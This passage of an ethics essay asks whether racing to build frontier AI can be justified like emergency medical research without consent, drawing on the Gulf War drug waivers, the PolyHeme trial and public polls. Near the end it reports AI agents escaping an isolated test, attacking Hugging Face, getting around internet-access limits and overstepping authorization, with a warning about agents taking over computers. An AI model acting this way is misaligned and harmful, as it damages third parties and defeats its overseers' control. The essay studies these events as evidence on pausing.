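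The climate case is also easier to defend than the AI race in one way. The carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warm even if nobody tried geoengineering, and spraying sulphates doesn't add to it. But building frontier AI to protect people from frontier AI adds to the danger it is meant to reduce.

### Emergencies that outlived or ran ahead of the evidence

The Manhattan Project also began as a response to a rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists had good reason to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August, although nobody had thought Japan was about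 to build one.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb program. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they had stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others hoped to end the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Gardiner describes a similar problem in geoengineering research and calls it institutional momentum. People want to justify what they have already spent, and a large project creates institutions whose purpose is to promote it.

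So a project can outlast the emergency that justified it, even when many of the people involved are sincere. The original fear may still have been reasonable, and ending the war with Japan may have been more than a pretext. Today's AI rivals are real, since anyone can try their products. But a developer that justifies its pace by pointing to a rival should be able to say in advance what news about that rival would make it slow down. Anthropic has tried to do this by promising to delay if it has a significant lead, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

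The alarm over the "missile gap" came before the evidence. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

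Both the people who estimated the Soviet missile threat and the Soviet Union itself had something to gain by exaggerating it. AI has the same problem. A company can raise money and resist regulation by describing its competitors as close and reckless, and a competitor that claims a breakthrough may be doing so for its investors. Under the court's test in the Danube case, the missile gap would have been an apprehended peril, not an established one. Rivals can catch up, however. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles by about 1970, though historians disagree about how much the American build-up provoked the Soviet one.

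### Doubts that there is an emergency at all

Some critics think AI is not the kind of technology that creates an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and people need time to reorganize their work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a more intelligent system must escape human control. They expect people to use audits, monitoring and restricted access to limit what AI systems may do, much as they limit other powerful machines.

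Narayanan and Kapoor don't think competition makes careless deployment unstoppable. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and expanded, while Cruise lost its permits in California after an accident and later closed its robotaxi business. A regulator could see the harm and identify the company responsible. This kind of oversight works for accidents small enough to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap for anyone using it to dispute the argument that states must race.

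In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) object that technology leaders who profit from AI also lead the public debate about its dangers, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. They also point out that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from past cases, as insurers can for ordinary accidents, but they still want people to take it seriously alongside other problems. A conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else check a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. Some of the loudest warnings also come from people like Russell who don't run AI companies.

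The evidence since then supports parts of each view. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their employment records and found that AI chatbots had barely changed earnings or working hours, although many people used them. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But METR reported that year that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organizations.

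These findings are compatible, because AI's skills can improve much faster than workplaces adopt it. But slow adoption is reassuring only about dangers that depend on wide adoption. The hackers didn't need it, and a system that escaped its developer's control wouldn't either. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right overall, there is no emergency to excuse research without consent, and developers should follow ordinary safety rules. If they are wrong, the danger may be real, but the developers would still be creating most of it.

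### Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

American officials often describe the contest with China as a race to a finish line. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The race argument depends on whether China's government is also trying to build such AI.

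Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubts that the danger exists apart from the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage. China's published plans emphasize putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, for instance, aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027. A country could pursue that goal with models somewhat behind the frontier.

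However, there is evidence that Chinese companies and the Chinese state are pursuing general AI. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said in 2025 that it was working towards superintelligence, and the founder of the AI company DeepSeek has long described human-level AI as his aim. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have documented Chinese state support for other routes to general AI, including research modelled on the brain. China's published plans might leave out a secret programme, and a government content to follow today could change its mind after a breakthrough.

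The two countries compete over chips, military uses and markets, but an American official who wants to excuse catastrophic risk needs evidence that China would build an uncontrolled superintelligence even if the United States held back. TIME's essay warns that talk of an arms race strengthens the case of people who want to race for their own reasons. Such talk could also persuade China to race. If the United States started a crash programme in the mistaken belief that China had one, China might well start one in response, and American officials could then cite it as proof that they had been right.

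## Whether the people at risk are unable to consent

Suppose a rival's AI is a real danger and a careful developer did nothing to create it. A medical researcher in a comparable position would still need consent from every patient able to give it. The FDA's emergency exception covers only people who cannot consent "as a result of their medical condition". Cardiac arrest, for example, threatens a patient's life and also makes him unconscious. The exception doesn't cover someone who is awake but lives far away, knows little medicine or would probably say no.

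Doctors judge capacity by what a person can do with information. *A Formative Qualitative Study on the Acceptability of Deferred Consent*, from Malawi, lists three abilities: understanding the relevant facts, retaining them and communicating a decision. It adds that capacity can be impaired by the circumstances of an emergency, such as a lack of time, as well as by the illness itself. This is broader than the American wording, and a defender of the AI race could try to use it to argue that people may lack capacity if the race leaves them no time to think. But the public has been hearing about the dangers of AI for years, which puts it in a very different position from a patient who has two minutes to consider a drug trial.

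### Patients who can partly decide

Many emergency patients are conscious but not fully alert. A woman having a stroke may understand that doctors want to try a new drug on her, but lose track when they explain that a computer will choose her treatment at random. Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit (2025), in *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research*, describe capacity to consent as a spectrum. Some patients with a stroke, or a heart suddenly too weak to pump enough blood, can give full consent, some can't communicate at all, and many could give what the paper calls partially informed consent. FDA guidance suggests that researchers should at least offer such people a chance to object, although little is known about the best way to do this.

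So patients may keep the power to refuse after they have lost the ability to consent. This makes sense because agreeing to a trial requires some grasp of its risks and alternatives, while a frightened patient who pushes the needle away has made a preference clear. Emergency doctors follow a similar rule in ordinary care. According to ACEP Now's *Does This Patient Have Decisional Capacity*, they should explain as much as time allows and may not override the explicit refusal of a patient who has capacity.

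A review board also has to decide what to do when only some eligible patients lack the capacity to consent. In *Emergency Care Research and Exception from Informed Consent*, published in the Hastings Center's journal on research ethics, Dickert, Goldkind and colleagues (2026) argue that boards should not require a fixed number of patients to need the exception before allowing it. They want boards to consider both the individual patient and the whole group the trial is meant to help.

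Suppose 1,000 stroke patients are eligible for a drug trial and 300 of them can't consent. If those 300 have the worst strokes, doctors may never learn whether the drug works in severe cases unless the trial includes them, which is a good argument for using the exception. If they resemble the other 700, a trial of the 700 might be enough. Either way, the researchers must ask the 700 for consent.

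Some specialists find the present rules too strict for these mixed groups. Brown and colleagues say the rules have pushed researchers on acute pain to limit their trials to the most severely ill patients, which can make the results less useful. Linke, Guyette and McMulan (2026), in *Pain Management Research in Prehospital Settings*, want to allow research without full consent even for some conditions that don't threaten life, if asking patients or their representatives is impractical. These arguments would help a defender of the AI race only if the public were in a position like that of a patient in severe pain in an ambulance.

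The argument against a fixed number means that counting the people who can't answer won't settle the question for AI. Billions of children and many adults with dementia can't make an informed decision about AI, but their incapacity doesn't excuse failing to ask everyone else.

### The soldiers of the Gulf War

The nearest American precedent for overriding competent adults concerns soldiers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia. Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, and the Defense Department looked for drugs that might protect the troops. It chose two that the FDA hadn't approved for that use, which the D.C. Circuit's *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991) describes:

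- *Pyridostigmine bromide* was a tablet that soldiers would take before a nerve gas attack to make the standard antidotes work better. Doctors already prescribed the drug for a muscle disease, at much higher doses.
- *Botulinum toxoid vaccine* was meant to protect against botulism, a form of poisoning that Iraq might cause deliberately. Laboratory workers had used it for more than 20 years.

Researchers couldn't ethically poison volunteers to test whether either product worked against a weapon. For pyridostigmine, all the evidence of effectiveness came from animals.

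Under the existing rules, doctors could use an unapproved drug without consent only if the patient's life was in danger and he couldn't communicate or give valid consent. Healthy soldiers awaiting battle didn't qualify, so the Defense Department asked for a new exception, which the FDA granted in December 1990. The law already let doctors proceed without consent where getting it was "not feasible", and the dispute was over what those words meant.

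The Defense Department claimed that the army couldn't accept a soldier's refusal, not that soldiers were unable to answer. In a letter that the FDA printed in *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), the department said that a soldier could not get out of the mission by refusing a drug, and that it would be wrong to send him into danger unprotected. If he collapsed from nerve gas, he would endanger his unit and the mission as well as himself. The department concluded that his preference could not decide the matter in combat, though it said it believed strongly in informed consent in peacetime.

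The FDA accepted this reasoning but added limits. It would consider each drug separately, and only for a specific military operation. A review board had to approve, and there had to be no satisfactory alternative. Each waiver would expire after a year or when the operation ended, whichever came first. Most importantly, withholding the drug had to be against the best interests of the soldiers who would receive it, so the military's needs alone were not enough.

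A soldier using the name John Doe sued in January 1991. He argued that consent is "not feasible" only when a person is unable to make or communicate a choice, which was how the FDA had previously applied the words. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in July, after the war had ended. Writing for the court, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg found the law ambiguous and deferred to the FDA's broader reading, in which "not feasible" could include "impracticable", because she found it reasonable. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought the end of the war had made the case moot.

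The decision is narrower than it may look. Doe had challenged the rule as a whole, so to win his constitutional claim he had to show that no use of it would be lawful, and the court said a future use might still violate soldiers' rights. The court also gave the agency a kind of deference that the Supreme Court abolished in 2024. The lower court had accepted the military's claim that handing out the drugs wasn't research, because its main purpose was to protect troops rather than to gain knowledge. A defender of AI development who relies on the case therefore needs to explain why releasing an AI model is more like protecting soldiers than like testing a product.

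### What happened to the waiver

More than 250,000 service members took pyridostigmine, according to *The History of the Interim Rule*, part of a study by the research institute RAND. In one corps that ordered 41,650 soldiers to take it, about half reported side effects. Record keeping was poor throughout, which later made it harder to investigate veterans' illnesses.

FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics* (1999) lists what went wrong. The agency had waived consent largely because the Defense Department promised to give soldiers written information about the drugs, but the department did not distribute the information sheet on pyridostigmine as required. Some soldiers took the wrong dose or ignored the order to take the drug. The military also failed to record vaccinations properly or to report bad reactions to pyridostigmine promptly.

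The vaccine's history raised a more basic doubt about the claim that refusal was unacceptable. The first military review board to consider the vaccine recommended asking for consent. A second military board then approved its use without consent, and the FDA couldn't establish whether anyone had told that board about the first one's recommendation. Commanders in the Gulf later decided to make the vaccine voluntary. The FDA concluded that the grounds for the waiver then no longer applied, so the military should have obtained and documented informed consent. It found that the military had not routinely done so.

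When the FDA asked the public in 1997 whether to keep the rule, 119 of 134 comments favoured revoking it. A former Army officer wrote that the Defense Department, as the largest training organization in the country, could tell soldiers about such drugs well before they needed them. The FDA had also asked whether soldiers could give consent in advance, at recruitment or in peacetime. Even if a battlefield is a bad place to ask soldiers for consent, that doesn't explain why nobody asked them earlier.

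RAND's *The Interim Rule and Its Alternatives* defended the waiver. It argued that bioethicists who treated the Nuremberg Code as an absolute bar were ignoring enemies who might kill thousands of soldiers with chemical weapons. It also warned that revoking the rule could force commanders to choose between obeying the FDA and protecting their troops. This is a serious argument for some kind of waiver, but a less persuasive one for letting the military judge its own case. RAND's doubts about requiring an independent review board are also hard to reconcile with the two boards' disagreement over the vaccine.

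Congress still allows consent to be waived for troops, but since October 1998 only the President, not the FDA, can waive it. The President must first find in writing that getting consent is not feasible, is against the soldiers' best interests or is not in the interests of national security. The FDA revoked its old rule in 1999 and issued stricter criteria for the first two grounds. These require, among other things, that the review board include at least three members from outside the federal government, that every soldier get an information sheet, and that the military track who received the drug. The law sets no standards for the national security ground, so a President who relies on it has much more freedom.

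### How far an AI race resembles a war

This precedent would appeal to a defender of racing. It allowed the authorities to override competent adults because of an enemy, on the grounds that one person's refusal could endanger others. The defender could argue that if American voters refused to let their developers compete, a reckless foreign developer might likewise endanger people who had no vote in America.

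American soldiers sent to the Gulf in 1990 had volunteered for a career in which officers could order them into danger, and military regulations already required them to accept some medical treatment. The people an AI company puts at risk have not accepted its authority in this way. A government has more authority over its citizens than a company does and can conscript them in wartime or quarantine them in an epidemic, so a national AI programme is closer to the Gulf War case than a commercial race is. Even then, conscription and quarantine rest on laws that define what officials may do.

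The drugs also didn't add to the danger they were meant to protect against. If pyridostigmine failed, a soldier might suffer side effects and still face the nerve gas. Frontier AI, however, adds to the danger its developers want to reduce, so only a defensive tool, such as one that repairs hospital software, closely resembles the tablets.

The requirement that the drug serve each soldier's own interests is less of a problem for the race argument. If a careful developer really lowers the risk of extinction, that could be in each person's interest, much as the tablets were. But this would be harder for a developer to show than it was for the Defense Department, which could point to years of medical use at higher doses and to Iraq's record of chemical attacks. The developer has mostly its own estimates of how dangerous its system and its rival's would be.

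The Gulf War also had a recognizable end. President Bush declared a ceasefire in late February 1991, and the waivers ended on 15 March, less than three months after the first was granted. A waiver for an AI race would need a similar limit, and anyone who renewed it would have to explain what had changed.

In 1990, the FDA accepted the military's argument for waiving the consent of soldiers under command and issued a rule that used "not feasible" broadly. That rule was still in force when the agency wrote the civilian emergency rule in 1996. For civilians, the agency tied "not feasible" to the patient's medical condition and refused to consider waivers for people who would say no.

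### Emergencies in which people could still refuse

In other emergencies, governments can accept weaker evidence without removing people's right to refuse. Since 2004, the FDA has been able to issue an emergency use authorization, which permits a medical product before full approval. For a treatment or vaccine, the agency needs reason to believe that it may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, which is a lower standard than for ordinary approval. But the law also directs the FDA, as far as practicable, to ensure that recipients know they may accept or refuse the product, and what the consequences and alternatives are.

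Millions of people received COVID-19 vaccines under such authorizations from December 2020. The right to refuse was limited, because the Justice Department concluded in July 2021 that the law required people to be told of the option to refuse but didn't stop employers from making vaccination a condition of work. The President could have waived that option for troops on national security grounds. Instead, the Defense Department made vaccination compulsory for them in August 2021, a day after the FDA fully approved a vaccine.

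In August 2014, Ebola was spreading through West Africa and doctors had no proven treatment. The World Health Organization asked a panel of experts whether doctors could offer patients drugs that nobody had properly tested in people. The panel agreed that they could, on conditions that included informed consent, freedom of choice and the involvement of the community. It also said that doctors had a duty to collect and share what they learned.

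Ebola patients were often very ill, time was short, and each case threatened other people. Health officials could isolate a contagious patient against his will, but under the panel's advice they couldn't use that power to make him take an untested drug.

These examples undermine the claim that a deadly emergency and poor evidence are enough to make consent impossible. They don't prove that AI developers need everyone's consent, because Hansson's dilemma doesn't arise for a drug that each patient can refuse separately.

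### Children, future people and baffled experts

About 2.4 billion people are under 18. Young children can't understand a decision about AI, and older ones may understand it but lack the legal right to decide. But when a sick child can't consent to treatment, doctors must ask the parents. A developer who wants to expose children to a risk of death would likewise have to ask their parents.

People not yet born are a harder case, because they can't speak now and have no parents to speak for them. A developer couldn't ask all of them even by waiting, since there would always be later generations. Every decision with effects over centuries has this problem, including where to bury nuclear waste. If being unable to ask future people removed the need to ask anyone, governments would never need the public's agreement for their most lasting decisions. A more reasonable response is to ask the living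 and require someone to argue for the interests of those who come later.

A defender might say that none of us can give informed consent to the risk from frontier AI, because nobody knows how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Leading researchers' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. On this view, if they can't understand the risk, a baker or a bus driver can't give informed consent to it.

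People can be able to consent to a risk even when nobody knows its full extent. When researchers first give a new drug to people, they don't know all of its effects. They tell volunteers this, and a volunteer can understand that the risk is uncertain and decide against taking it. A developer could likewise tell the public that experts disagree about whether its system might kill everyone, and most adults would understand enough of that to have an opinion.

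A doctor in an ambulance may decide for an unconscious patient partly because she can reason about his condition and he can't. But if neither the public nor the developer knows how dangerous an AI system is, the public's ignorance is no reason to let the developer decide for them. The developer may know more about how it built the system, but it can explain that to the public.

The more natural response to ignorance is to wait and learn more. Waiting won't make an unconscious man able to consent in time, but a year of research might teach everyone much more about an AI system. Bostrom would object that researchers learn most once they can test the powerful system itself, so a very early pause may teach them little. If he is right, that supports careful testing before release, which would also give people a later chance to consent or refuse with better information.

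### Whether legislators can answer for everyone else

When a patient lacks the capacity to consent, his wife may be able to decide for him as his legally authorized representative. For a whole population, the closest equivalent seems to be a legislature. Its members have legal authority to decide for others, and they can question experts for weeks before voting on something most voters have no time to study.

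But a patient's wife can decide for him only because he can't, and once he recovers he makes his own decisions. Legislators are elected to represent many people who can speak for themselves, so their authority doesn't imply that voters lack capacity. It also doesn't normally let them enroll a particular competent adult in a dangerous drug trial, although Congress came close to allowing that for soldiers in 1998.

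The soldiers' case shows what a legislature can do. After years of public criticism, Congress decided to allow soldiers' consent to be overridden, specified who could do it and on what grounds, and required the Defense Department to notify congressional committees of any waiver. Many people may think Congress decided badly, particularly about national security, but it decided openly, and voters could find out who was responsible.

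So far, AI laws have mostly required developers to assess, report or manage serious risks, which is different from deciding how large a risk of catastrophe developers may impose on the public. Anyone who says that legislators have consented on everyone's behalf should be able to name a vote in which they accepted such a risk. A legislature's failure to agree on a bill is not permission, just as a relative's failure to answer the telephone is not consent to enroll a patient in a study.

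Legislators are best suited to speak for children and future generations, who can't speak for themselves, but even then they need to act in the interests of the people they represent. Doctors would be right to worry if a patient's representative stood to inherit the patient's house, and voters have similar reason to worry if legislators depend on money from the companies whose risks they are judging.

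### What people have said when asked

The public has already given some answers. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults about the trade-off between safety rules and speed. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Because the question stated the trade-off, the result is more informative than general support for "safe AI". But data security is a much more familiar concern than extinction, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly about the security of their financial data.

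Surveys about more powerful AI have found similar majorities. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Five per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

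Both sponsors wanted stricter limits, and a question that mentions proof of safety invites agreement. Even so, a developer who makes the race argument admits that its system might cause a catastrophe, so it can't also claim to have met the condition set by most respondents to the American question.

Broader surveys show more mixed feelings. In October 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, a majority of American registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Neither survey asked whether people would accept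 a chance of extinction, and Pew's didn't include China.

Some people have objected more publicly by signing the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people later signed.

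The signatures on the statement are good evidence that competent people, some of whom know the technology extremely well, have considered the risk and refused it. They don't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to sign, and even 100,000 signers are a tiny share of humanity. The statement also doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in.

### Why an objection matters even if it isn't a vote

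Under the consent substitute model, researchers may proceed without consent only if they have no compelling reason to think that taking part conflicts with the patients' values or interests. In ordinary emergency care, doctors similarly presume that an unconscious patient would want necessary treatment "unless there is evidence to the contrary", as Merck Manuals' *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity* puts it. If they find a document in which the patient refused that treatment, they can no longer presume consent.

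Polls are weaker evidence than a signed refusal, because they don't show what any particular person wants. But if 64 per cent of Americans object to superhuman AI without proof of safety, a developer can't reasonably presume that any given American agrees to it. Even if only 30 per cent objected, that would be a serious problem, since the developer would be exposing all the objectors to the risk.

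Medicine can partly deal with such a minority by letting people opt out, but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, finds that opting out is hard even with everyday products, because someone who turns off location tracking in one app may still need it to order a taxi in another. She thinks people can still resist by setting boundaries and organizing against particular uses. Avoiding chatbots may protect some of a person's privacy, but it doesn't protect them from a system that escapes its developer's control.

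Defenders of racing can fairly say that pollsters usually ask the wrong question. They argue that someone will build the technology anyway, and a person who opposes superhuman AI might still prefer a careful American company to build it before a careless foreign one. A 2024 poll of about 1,000 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, came closer to testing this. In it, 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over rushing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. That suggests mentioning a race doesn't automatically change people's minds, but it doesn't show what they would say if they were convinced that a rival was a year from building an uncontrolled superintelligence.

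Polls have other limits. A respondent may never have thought about superintelligence before seeing the question, and might answer differently after a day with experts from both sides. Someone who tells a pollster he wants a ban may care much more about food prices when he votes. Even a large majority of respondents can't give or refuse consent for people who weren't asked.

A developer could therefore believe in good faith that the public is mistaken about the race. Doctors face the same situation when a patient refuses a drug because he misunderstands what it does. They explain the drug again and ask him again, but they may not give it to him without his consent, as they might if he were unconscious.

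## Whether the alternatives to racing are unproven or unsatisfactory

Even when a patient can't speak for himself, the regulation allows research without consent only if the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. "Unsatisfactory" can mean that a treatment hardly works, or only that it has drawbacks and a newer one might do better. For a developer who appeals to the AI race, the equivalent of the available treatments is the ways of avoiding the race, such as a pause or a treaty. These have drawbacks, so the developer's case is much easier to make under the second meaning.

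### The PolyHeme trial

In the mid-2000s the two meanings were central to a dispute over PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from expired human blood. People who bleed heavily can die because too little oxygen reaches their organs. Ambulance crews had no blood to give them, only saline, which replaces lost fluid but carries no oxygen. PolyHeme carried oxygen, and crews could give it to anyone without matching blood types.

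The trial had two phases. In the ambulance, patients received either PolyHeme or saline at random, without consent. At the hospital, the saline group got ordinary blood as needed, but the PolyHeme group kept getting PolyHeme instead, up to six units over as long as 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent for this second phase from the patient or a representative. If nobody consented or refused, the patient stayed in the trial.

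Three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected to the hospital phase in an open letter to review boards, which Senator Charles Grassley (2006) forwarded to the FDA. They did not object to the ambulance phase, because saline can't correct severe blood loss and the patients had no better option. But hospitals have blood, which is the standard treatment and has a good record. The bioethicists concluded that the waiver "should cease to apply as soon as suitable blood is at hand", and that doctors then needed actual consent to withhold it. Several review boards had already refused to approve the trial for this reason.

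Northfield's chief executive, Steven Gould, disagreed, and the company argued that blood is unsatisfactory in some cases. Its defenders pointed out that patients who receive transfusions suffer more organ failure. Kipnis, King and Nelson answered that badly injured people also get more bandages, which doesn't mean that bandages harm them. They accepted that PolyHeme might turn out to be better than blood and that researchers should compare the two, but only in patients who had consented.

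The FDA's guidance gave the company some support. Stonecipher (2007) explains in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* that the agency had said in 1998 that a treatment counts as unproven or unsatisfactory whenever experts are uncertain whether the new one is at least as good. Blood works in about 75 per cent of cases, so there was room for uncertainty. But Stonecipher thought the condition would exclude hardly anything if imperfect treatments counted as unsatisfactory, since almost any treatment can be improved.

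Other defenders of the trial, whose arguments Apte reviewed in a McGill University journal, said that researchers can't properly assess an emergency treatment if the consent waiver ends while most patients are still incapacitated. Incapacity made it hard to ask patients for consent, but it doesn't explain why they should go without blood, which doctors could have given an unconscious patient as easily as a conscious one.

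The 12-hour phase was meant to simulate a battlefield or a remote area where no blood is available. But according to the review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, the median patient reached the hospital in 26 minutes. Civilians in American cities therefore went without blood for hours, largely so that doctors could learn how to treat wounded soldiers.

Moore and colleagues published the results for 714 patients in 2009. Within 30 days, 13.4 per cent of the patients assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6 per cent of the control group. Among patients whose treatment had followed the protocol, the figures were 11.1 and 9.3 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain them, but Northfield had needed to show that PolyHeme was not much worse than standard care, and it failed to do so. *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers*, a second review, recounts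 that the FDA refused to approve the product in May 2009 and the company went bankrupt. Because the PolyHeme group went through both phases, it is impossible to tell from the death rates whether any harm came from using PolyHeme in the ambulance or in the hospital. The objection to the hospital phase would have been just as strong if PolyHeme had saved lives, since nobody knew the outcome when doctors withheld the blood.

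A patient in the PolyHeme trial had the same injury in the ambulance and half an hour later in the hospital, but by then a good treatment was available. So the available treatments have to be unproven or unsatisfactory at every stage of a trial. A developer might likewise have had no real alternative to racing when it began, but have one now. It would need to keep checking, and it should not carry on just because nobody has told it to stop, as the PolyHeme trial did.

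### A pause by one company

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, both stopped some of their work during 2026. OpenAI first did so after an incident in July. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

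In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September another agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

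Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, or later if security wasn't good enough by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

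So far these pauses don't seem to have made either company lose its place. Amodei said that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet three months after that delay ended, Karpf, a critic of the company, described Anthropic as winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only 11 days, rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the November delay, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article. The rise is hard to interpret, because the company joined a major share index that day and index funds had to buy the stock. But it is some evidence against Stuart Russell's view that investors would dismiss anyone who stopped alone, at least if the stop is short.

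Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, which reposts news and commentary. Google must have started work on those models before Anthropic's delay, so the releases don't prove that it took advantage of the pause. They do show that Anthropic's restraint didn't stop its rivals from releasing models.

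The pauses were also less disruptive than they sound. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research during the delay and released new versions of two models on 9 November. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay was. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

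Amodei's estimates of companies' leads suggest how long one company could pause on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a company leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week pause would use up about half of that lead. It would also use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies, which is about the largest lead Amodei thinks likely. A year-long pause would use up both leads. A company's ability to take several short pauses therefore does not show that it could take a long one.

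The short pauses still weaken the claim that a developer in a race has no choice, because the developer did have a choice for those weeks. A developer who says it can't stop should be able to say how long it could pause.

A pause by one company gives the public only limited protection. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected people from one unreliable product, but a model can do harm without being released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an internal model that OpenAI had never released. A pause by one company also does nothing about other companies' models. Fudan University, summarizing a report on how a pause might work, says this is why one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less than laboratories pausing at the same time.

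### A slowdown by several companies

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international means of controlling the pace of the most advanced AI development. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if they needed to, so that nobody who slowed down would lose the lead to someone else. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

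In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and said that developers must slow down now. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that developers in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments finally seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

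Amodei said he had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought today's models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's argument that a pause is most useful late, although Amodei wants the slowdown to begin before the most dangerous systems exist.

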